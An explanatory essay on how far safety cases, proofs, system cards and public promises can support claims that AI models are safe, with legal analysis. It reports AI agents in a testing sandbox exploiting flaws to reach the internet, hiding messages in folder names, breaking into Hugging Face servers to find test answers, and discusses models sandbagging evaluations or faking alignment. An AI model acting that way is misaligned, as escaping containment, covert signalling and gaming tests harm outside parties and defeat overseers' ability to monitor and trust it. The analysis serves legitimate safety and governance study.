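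If each leg leaves 5% doubt and the legs are independent, the chance that both fail is 5% × 5% = 0.25%. But suppose 2 percentage points of each leg's 5% come from a shared assumption, such as that the written specification covers every hazard. Then there is a 2% chance that the assumption is false and both legs fail. If the assumption is true, each leg still has about a 3.1% chance of failing for separate reasons, so both fail about 0.09% of the time. The total doubt is about 2.1%, more than eight times as much as for independent legs.

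| Number of legs, each with 5% doubt | Doubt left if they are independent | Doubt left if 2 points are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.003% |

With a shared assumption, a third leg adds almost nothing, and the developer would do better to spend the money checking the specification.

Software engineers had already met this problem when they tried to make computers more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini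 explain that this can happen even if the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Several versions were still more reliable than one, but by much less than if their failures had been independent.

Testers also can't easily show that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. Testers who ran them for a year would probably see no joint failures. If they assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate of three in 100 million hours, which is hundreds of times too low.

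Argument legs can go wrong in the same way, since two reviewers may find the same point difficult. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled a simplified safety case with one leg based on testing and another on verification, which checks the software against its specification. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt left by the first to a third, a useful reduction but far smaller than the twentyfold one in the example with independent legs. They also found that a second leg could reduce confidence even when its evidence was entirely favourable, but they did not say how often this happens with real systems.

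Good news can make a claim less credible. Suppose, for example, that engineers have tested the software that keeps a train's doors shut and think there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. It would be unsafe only if the specification left out a hazard, such as the train rolling backwards, so that nobody tested for it. Another team now tries to prove that the software meets the specification. Proofs are easier when a specification leaves out the difficult cases, so the team has a 90% chance of succeeding if the specification is incomplete but only a 50% chance if it is complete. If the team succeeds, the chance that the software is unsafe rises to about 8.7%.

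Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. The first was that any such black holes would decay almost at once, according to several theories. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and similar ones created by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth and already done their damage. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the three arguments much stronger together than any one alone. But Giddings and Mangano wrote all three, and could have made the same mistake more than once. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, which they consider the most effective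 way to remove errors.

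## What AI safety cases and proofs can support, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They did so without a theory of model behavior comparable to the well-tested theories of matter that physicists can start from when they argue that a collider is safe. Developers train a model and then run tests to find out what it can do.

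### What the developer claims

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case in which the developer states a safety objective, argues that the model meets it, gives evidence, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers should assume that the model is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer has to show that it followed its safety policy and explain why following the policy makes the model safe.

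The sample case concludes that the model "does not pose unacceptable risk", where unacceptable risk means at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer would have to write a new case if the model improved too much, for instance through further training that used over 10% of the original training's computing power.

Because this is a claim about risk, it could be true of a model that went on to cause a disaster. The developer also couldn't confirm the claim by waiting, since by the 3/N rule that would take about 30 million years without such an event.

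Developers therefore have to rely on arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds:

- Inability: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the model couldn't cause one given the measures that contain it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause great harm but will behave well.
- Deference: credible AI advisers assert that the model is safe.

For an inability argument, a developer needs to know only what the model can't do, and tests give direct evidence of that. But *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will both eventually fail, because both require the model's abilities to stay below some level. Control arguments assume that the people who attack the system to find its weaknesses are at least as good at this as the model is. Once that assumption is doubtful, developers will have to argue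 that the model won't use the abilities it has, which is much harder to test.

A developer who defers to an AI adviser is passing on an assurance that is not their own. Austin was more willing to allow this than Paterson is. Paterson's caution seems wiser here, since the developer may be unable to check the basis for the adviser's claims.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way to build and judge safety cases. Its standard, called indefeasibility, requires the makers of a case to be sure that they have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but the makers must know about, examine and consciously accept them.

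Each step of the argument should also be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. Suppose a lift's cable is strong enough, its brake works and its doors can't open between floors. These claims prove the lift is safe only if nothing else about it can hurt anyone. The engineers therefore also have to claim that their list of hazards is complete, and give evidence for it. The list may still be incomplete, but reviewers will know to check it.

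Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also separate what engineers have measured from what they would like to conclude. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in damaged aircraft that had returned, and found more in the fuselage than in the engines. The count was accurate, but the obvious conclusion, that the fuselage needed armour, was wrong. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, because aircraft hit there hadn't come back.

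The test of indefeasibility comes from epistemology. Some philosophers responded to Gettier cases by arguing that a justified true belief is knowledge only if it has no undefeated defeaters. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) would like engineers to know that their systems are safe, but he thinks only an omniscient being could be sure of the truth, so he settles for well-justified belief. He calls a belief indefeasible when there is no new information that would change our evaluation, "or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any".

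If no information existed that would overturn the case, the system would have to be safe, because the fact that it was unsafe would itself overturn the case. The more realistic version of the test is much weaker. It requires only that people can't think of any such information, and they can fail to imagine a hazard that exists. A case can therefore pass in practice and still have a false conclusion, which nobody could know to be true. People can also know things without an indefeasible case. A small child can know that a door is locked without having considered any doubts, though she couldn't make such a case for it.

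The test is closer in structure to second-order knowledge. For example, an operator has a platform that can carry any load under 100 and a gauge with a margin for error of 5. When the load is 92, she can't rule out any load from 87 to 97, but none of these would overturn her conclusion that the platform is within its limit. If Williamson is right about margins for error, however, the load could be 96 for all she knows, and at 96 she couldn't rule out 101. She therefore can't be sure that no remaining doubt would overturn her conclusion, even though none would. To be sure, she needs a load under 90, which is also what she needs to know that she knows the platform is within its limit.

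Assurance 2.0 thus requires people to examine their own grounds, as Turri does, but not to be right. The nurse who checked her thermometer's certificate partly meets this requirement, while the boy at the harbour doesn't meet it at all, because he never wondered whether his three witnesses were reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby also plan a "metacase", a case about the case, for the people who assess it. Salow's worry about extra levels of knowledge applies here, since a metacase might expose mistakes in the argument without adding any evidence about the system.

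Rushby uses this kind of confidence to explain how regulators can reasonably certify aircraft software that nobody can test for a billion hours. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and f the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have faults. Its chance of getting through n flights is:

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n

This never falls below p, however large n is. If a good safety case makes engineers 90% confident that the software has no faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing. They can then address much of the remaining 10% through experience, by starting with a few aircraft and using those aircraft's record to justify flying more.

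Nobody can argue this way for a frontier model, because nobody is 90% confident that such a model has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, but they had flight controls and nuclear plants in mind, and they treat AI separately.

### How confident a developer can be

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The argument's two main parts are that the model wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

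A safety claim is separate from the confidence that people should have in it. A forecaster may say that tomorrow will be sunny, and experience may show that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, when a developer claims that a model poses no unacceptable risk, a decision-maker still needs to know how often arguments like the developer's turn out to be sound. Weather forecasts can be checked against years of records, but almost no such records exist for frontier AI.

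Barrett and colleagues took a small, seven-part fragment of the case in which every part had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%. A full case has many more parts. With 70 parts, the developer would need about 99.93% confidence in each.

These figures assume that the parts are independent, and Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. The figures also come from two methods of calculation that Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending for general use in August 2025. One multiplies the confidence in each part and the other adds up the doubts. Both ignore how the parts support the whole, so deleting a branch of the argument, along with its evidence, raises the calculated confidence.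 The 99.3% is therefore only a rough guide, but it illustrates how quickly small doubts add up in a long argument.

A developer can also make a weaker claim, which is easier to support. For example, it could say that the probability of a model causing cyber damage above a certain amount is below a certain figure, rather than that the model poses no cyber risk.

To make the probabilities less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts. Other people can repeat this procedure more easily than they could with human experts. But the models may share mistakes, in which case the panel will reach the same wrong answer each time. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

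### Criticism from safety engineering

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the method behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case when they begin the design, and update it until they retire the system. But most work on safety cases for frontier AI is about whether to release a model that already exists.

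In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step in the argument for its safety. An AI developer who argues mainly that it tested a finished model and found nothing wrong would not satisfy regulators in any other safety-critical industry.

They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the developer goes from the measurement to the useful conclusion without explaining how the first supports the second.

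Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the developer has already made. The alignment researcher Greenblatt has complained that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development.

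They are surely right that developers should start earlier. But their comparison with engines is less helpful, because engineers can calculate how a thicker fan blade will behave. A developer that removes dangerous material from a model's training data has to test the model to see how much difference this made. Starting earlier would give the developer more evidence, but most of it would still come from tests.

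### Making understanding part of the case

A good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that it is now weaker evidence, because developers work under more time pressure and AI can produce coherent documents that no human really understands.

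They propose adding an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, and a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case in which the decision-maker claims that their own understanding is sufficient. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the choice to frame the decision in that way. On each of these, the decision-maker should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They must also list what they don't understand, consider whether it matters, and treat any unease as a possible sign of a defeater.

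Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write code for its robots. The company worries that the agent might scheme, that is, secretly pursue its own aims. Trying to justify their understanding led Barrett and colleagues to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which counts in the method's favour. They also devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't clear how well they measure understanding.

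This is the nearest thing in AI safety to Turri's requirement that guarantors know that they know, because decision-makers have to defend a claim about their own epistemic standing. However, Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding, which allows simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the purpose. For example, an engineer may understand a lift well while treating its cable as equally strong along its whole length, even though she can't know this because it is false.

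A decision-maker who understood a weak safety case would have good reason not to release the model, and might realise at once why new bad news mattered, even though understanding the case doesn't improve its evidence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs as well as tests. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. They propose giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee with three components:

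- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The world model describes how her body responds to insulin and food, and the specification requires that her blood sugar never fall below a certain level. The verifier proves that no dose the system chooses will take it below that level. If she takes up long-distance running and the world model leaves out exercise, she may still collapse, although the proof contains no mistake. To conclude that the pump is safe for her, her doctor needs three premises:

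1. In every situation that fits the world model, the system meets the specification.
2. The patient's situation fits the world model.
3. A system that meets the specification is safe for her.

The verifier establishes only the first. If the doctor has 1% doubt about the world model and 1% about the specification, her doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 2%, however good the proof is. She knows that the pump is safe only if she also knows that both are right, and for that she needs medical evidence. If Turri is right, she must know that she knows these things before she can guarantee the pump to the patient.

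Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the world model, and give a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
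|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

If the pump takes one step a minute, 10,000 steps is about a week. These are minimum figures, because a mistake in the world model won't always harm the patient. But to guarantee the pump for a week with 99.9% confidence, the doctor would need to know that the model is wrong at most about once in 10 million steps.

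Critics can object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a safety guarantee. One of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is no stronger than the model justifies. This is true, but the guarantee may then be too weak to be useful, and the developer also has to know how uncertain the model is.

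Another reply is that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system needs to find only one way to cause harm and can change its plan as it goes, while the maker of a safety guarantee has to account for every way. The system might also hold its knowledge of the world internally, where nobody could inspect it.

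They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because reviewers can then challenge the assumptions, though they still need evidence to settle whether the assumptions are true.

Writing the specification can be just as hard. A developer might want to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The developer could instead try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who warned that a mathematical proof can establish that a program satisfies a formal specification but not that the specification is useful.

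The approach's greatest strength is that the proof doesn't depend on the AI system's cooperation. A system that behaves well only during tests can deceive a tester but can't make a false theorem true. AI has also become much better at writing formal proofs since 2024, so the first premise is getting easier to establish. Developers still need evidence from outside the proof for the other two premises.

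### Checking claims instead of certifying systems

Navaie doubts that any finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of general-purpose AI, because people can ask it an almost unlimited range of things. Navaie's code for AI safety research therefore aims to make researchers' claims easier to check, and "does not certify that any AI system is safe". Researchers' duties under the code include matching the strength of each claim to the evidence, publishing their failures, and having at least one independent team try to break any major safety result. A claim could meet all these requirements and still be false, but readers would be more likely to find out.

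Navaie also assessed ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%. One person classified all the papers, and a larger study is under way. Even so, independent checking is unlikely to be common in the field, although Ord and colleagues thought it the best way to remove errors from a safety argument.

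### What developers say in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model that describes their tests and the risks they found. Some statements in these cards commit the developer to more than others.

When a system card asserts that a model has not crossed the developer's risk threshold for biological weapons, the developer should be able to explain how it knows. This assertion is narrower than saying that the model is safe, and it doesn't guarantee that nobody could use the model to make such a weapon.

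A critic might agree with this judgement but doubt that the developer's tests would catch a sudden jump in ability. If the critic is right, the developer might have judged a model that had made such a jump the same way. The developer's belief about the actual model can still be true, and the belief is safe in the epistemologists' sense if a jump could not easily have happened. To guarantee that it would notice when a model crossed the threshold, the developer would need better tests or another reason to rule out a jump.

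A developer that isn't sure whether a model has crossed the threshold might add safeguards as though it had. This precaution doesn't require the developer to claim that the model is dangerous. Developers need much less evidence to justify adding safeguards than to justify saying that they aren't needed.

Some statements are only about what the developer observed. For example, a model might give the answer it thinks its trainers expect instead of the one it thinks is right, so that training won't change its values. The developer might report the episode and add that it saw no wider pattern of such behaviour. It is much easier for the developer to know that it saw no such pattern than to know that none exists.

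A developer might report that a model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. The developer is well placed to know what happened in its own tests, but to claim that the model won't sabotage monitoring in ordinary use, it would also have to know that the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every conclusion from tests relies on some such assumption.

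### When a model does less than it can

Developers often infer from a low test score that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This inference fails if the model scores low on purpose. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so even a reassuring result may be a sign of deception. In a test for a dangerous ability, that result is a low score. A developer who has grounds to suspect deception has a defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the low score shows the model lacks the ability.

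Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It runs a test that a model with this ability would fail 5% of the time and a model without it would fail 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 0.6%. But if a model with the ability also had a 20% chance of failing deliberately, it would fail 24% of the time. The chance that a model that failed has the ability would then be about 2.7%, more than four times as high.

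Harder or longer tests of the same kind would help only a little. Even if the test caught every dangerous model that tried its best, the chance would still be about 2.3%. Rushby similarly distinguishes defeaters that engineers can reduce by testing more from those that undermine the tests themselves, such as a faulty method of judging the results. The possibility that a model fails deliberately is a defeater of the second kind.

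A model that openly refused to take the test would mislead nobody, because the testers would know that the score didn't measure its ability.

Developers could look for hidden failures by giving the model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. If the scores stay the same, developers have less reason to suspect that the model is holding back, though it could be holding back on both versions. If models can hold back unnoticed, this would also weaken control arguments that rely on monitors to catch this behaviour, and deference arguments that rely on AI advisers to do their best work when they assess safety.

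## Public safety promises by AI developers and the law on them, 2024 to 2026

Besides publishing system cards, which describe tests already run, developers make promises about what they will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

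A company can sign the commitments without vouching for the safety of any model. It breaks them only if it later goes ahead with a model that is over the threshold. But if a company says it monitors its tests and it doesn't, the statement is false when it is made. Companies often put promises and factual claims like these in the same framework, although they need different grounds for each.

### Whether a company can know that it will pause

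In a policy paper later in 2026, OpenAI promised to "slow or stop" work on systems that it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. On Beddor's view, people should promise to do something only if they know they will do it. To know that it will pause, a company must know that it will notice the danger, that its managers will then choose to stop, and that investors or directors won't overrule them. A pause hurts a company most when a rival is about to overtake it, so competition makes it harder to know that managers will stop and that they won't be overruled.

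Suppose the directors think there is a 5% chance each year that commercial pressure will lead the company to abandon its promise to pause. Over five years, the chance is about 23%. If Beddor is right that a man in a deadly lottery can't promise his family that he won't win, these directors certainly can't promise to pause.

Marušić would be more lenient. He thinks a smoker may promise to stop despite discouraging statistics, because stopping is up to him. But the directors who promise to pause may have left by the time a pause is needed, and they can't ensure through their own resolve that their successors will keep the promise.

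Liberman's account is also less lenient than it first seems. She sometimes allows promises when the only doubt comes from outside circumstances. A rival's new model is an outside circumstance, but unlike a late flight, which prevents a passenger from arriving on time, it only gives a company more to lose by pausing. A company that gave in would have failed through lack of will, and Liberman thinks doubt about one's will should stop people from promising.

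Companies have dealt with this problem partly by promising less. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped the commitment to pause alone, arguing that if it did so, the least careful developers would set the pace.

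A company can more easily know that it will keep a conditional promise, so on Beddor's view these revisions are an improvement. The public may disagree. If a landlord promises to lock the front door every night, and a year later announces that he will lock it only if the neighbours lock theirs, he has been open about the change. But his tenants chose the flat because of the first promise, and the door will now be left unlocked whenever the neighbours forget to lock theirs.

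OpenAI's promise to "slow or stop" is easier to keep than it looks, because OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are sufficient. The company may well know that it will stop when it thinks it should, but outsiders learn much less from such a promise than from one with a fixed threshold that others can check.

There is some evidence that OpenAI will pause development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold. But by Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, one success in one attempt leaves a 1/3 chance of failure next time. The pause also followed a public embarrassment, when stopping is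 easiest to justify to investors.

### What OpenAI said about its testing

An attack by OpenAI's own agents embarrassed the company. Agents are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Before the attack, OpenAI had made several public statements about how it secured and monitored its work.

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI said it was relying on "access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring". Egress controls limit what a computer can send to other networks. OpenAI was writing mainly about customers who might misuse its models, and it added that "no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse in cybersecurity" without severely hampering people who use the models for defence.

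OpenAI (2026) was less guarded in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how it complied with laws in California and Europe. In a passage about security for its frontier models, it wrote that "environments are continuously monitored". In a list of measures against insider threats, it wrote: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which a model can run code without affecting anything outside.

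That July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They also shared their discoveries by hiding messages in its folder names. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report adds that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

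OpenAI has since said that it had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It acknowledged that these were "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools" and "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Its ordinary cybersecurity monitoring was running, and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

OpenAI also reported that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It had improved those monitors by studying this attack, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the earlier monitors, which weren't running at the time, would have done.

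### California's allegations and OpenAI's answer

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public". He claims that OpenAI assured people that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", while it broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous.

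No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's own technical report supports one of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from that report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

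The California Attorney General and OpenAI describe the discovery of the attack differently. The Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, that OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and that OpenAI connected the two on 20 July after contacting Hugging Face. Either way, the break-in had begun more than a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

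*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It complains that California appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The quoted reply is a reasonable defence of what OpenAI did after the attack, but it doesn't address what OpenAI told the public beforehand, which is part of what the lawsuit is about.

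In its technical report, OpenAI comes closer to answering the charge that the incident was foreseeable, blaming "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit flaws in software, and they could reach Artifactory. There was a real possibility that one of them would find a flaw in it, even if nobody could have been expected to predict the exact sequence of flaws the agents used.

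### Judging the statements

Whether OpenAI's statements were true depends on how much they covered. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI could argue that it was describing only how it protects its models from theft, not how it protects the public. The table assumes that readers took the framework to cover testing as well, as a member of the public might.

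| Statement | As an assertion | Turri's KK account | Lawlor's account | Paterson's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI relies on egress controls and monitoring | Proper | Not a guarantee | Not an assurance against escape | Not a guarantee |
| It continuously monitors its environments | Proper if it means security alerts, improper if it includes models' reasoning | Somebody had to check which runs the monitors covered | OpenAI had to rule out that its riskiest tests lacked a monitor | Not a guarantee, because OpenAI offered no compensation |
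| It runs models in sandboxes with restricted egress | Proper as a description of the design | OpenAI could meet this for the design, but not for a claim that agents couldn't escape | OpenAI had to rule out a hidden flaw in the sandbox | Not a guarantee, because OpenAI offered no compensation |

OpenAI's statement from December 2025 is the easiest to defend because it claimed the least. OpenAI did rely on the measures it described, and it told readers not to expect complete protection. A critic could object that this warning was about misuse by customers and gave readers no reason to worry about OpenAI's own tests.

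The sentence about continuous monitoring is the hardest to defend. If it meant that monitors were reading the reasoning of every model under test, it was false, so nobody could have known it or known that they knew it. It also fails Lawlor's test, since a reasonable person would want to be sure that the monitors covered tests in which OpenAI had switched off other safeguards. If OpenAI meant only that security software was monitoring its network, the sentence was true, and anyone who asked the monitoring staff one question could have known that they knew it was true, but a reader had no way to tell that this was the meaning.

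The sentence about sandboxes was accurate, because OpenAI did restrict egress by default, although the agents got round the restriction. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox. Those tests were good evidence that the sandbox would withstand attacks the testers had thought of, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand models better than the testers at finding flaws. On Lawlor's account, OpenAI could have assured people that it used sandboxes, but not that the sandboxes would contain the agents.

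Paterson's definition excludes all these statements because OpenAI never promised to compensate anyone if they proved wrong. For the largest risks, such a promise might mean little, since no company may be able to pay. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they report that Anthropic had just told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

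The groups argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and cite the companies' own warnings as evidence. The frank statements that keep a developer from overclaiming therefore also help to show that it knew about the danger. It would be a pity if developers responded by saying less about the risks. Courts could discourage this by counting a warning in the developer's favour when deciding whether it misled people, even if they count the same warning against it when deciding whether it was careless.

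### A claim whose evidence stays secret

Sometimes a developer has a good reason to withhold its evidence. Suppose two AI companies announce that each has found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They don't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, because those details would help attackers. Readers would have no more evidence than they had for OpenAI's statement about monitoring.

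But they might not have to rely only on the companies. A government's cybersecurity agency could examine the discovery and confirm that it is new and valid. The agency wouldn't have made the discovery independently, but it could judge the claim for itself, and it would have no product to sell. In Paterson's terms, the agency would be more like a friend who has met the cat-sitter than one who only repeats a recommendation.

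Claims like this are also unusually easy to check in private. A company that can break a cipher can show it by decoding messages that an outsider has encrypted, without revealing its method. A company has no comparable way to show that its agents can't escape, because an outsider who sees them fail to escape a hundred times learns little about the next, more capable model. If the two companies added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that would be harder to know, because it depends partly on what other people have discovered and kept secret.

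### What the law requires a speaker to know

California's main law on statements like OpenAI's is SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published frameworks. The law exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

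SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below this threshold. OpenAI's statements could still fall under the law, because OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with it, and the framework covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

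The exemption resembles the norm that Douven and Lackey propose for assertion, which requires reasonable belief rather than knowledge. The exemption would protect Maria, whose generally accurate inventory wrongly listed a Rolex, but not a spokesman who sincerely believed something he should have checked. It also matches what most participants in the experiments on assertion thought fair, although the speakers in those stories had little at stake.

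SB 53 also turns some promises into legal duties. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the developer another reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to make them vague. Fortune (2026) reported in February on a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". Austin would have noticed that OpenAI said it was confident rather than that it knew, since it could have been confident and still have broken the law.

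Bonta sued under two older laws, a public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts treat a practice as fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company acted in good faith. This may be one reason he used that law.

Xinhua reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as repayments and court orders to stop the alleged practices. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every person a misleading statement reached. The court orders could matter more than either sum because they could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

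The Federal Trade Commission polices advertising in the United States. Its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Good evidence found afterwards doesn't excuse a company that lacked this basis. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, such as "tests prove", the company must have at least that support.

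In 2025, the commission applied this rule to Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general writing, little better than chance. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. By the 3/N rule, as few as 150 correct answers in a row on a fair sample would have supported a claim of 98% accuracy with 95% confidence.

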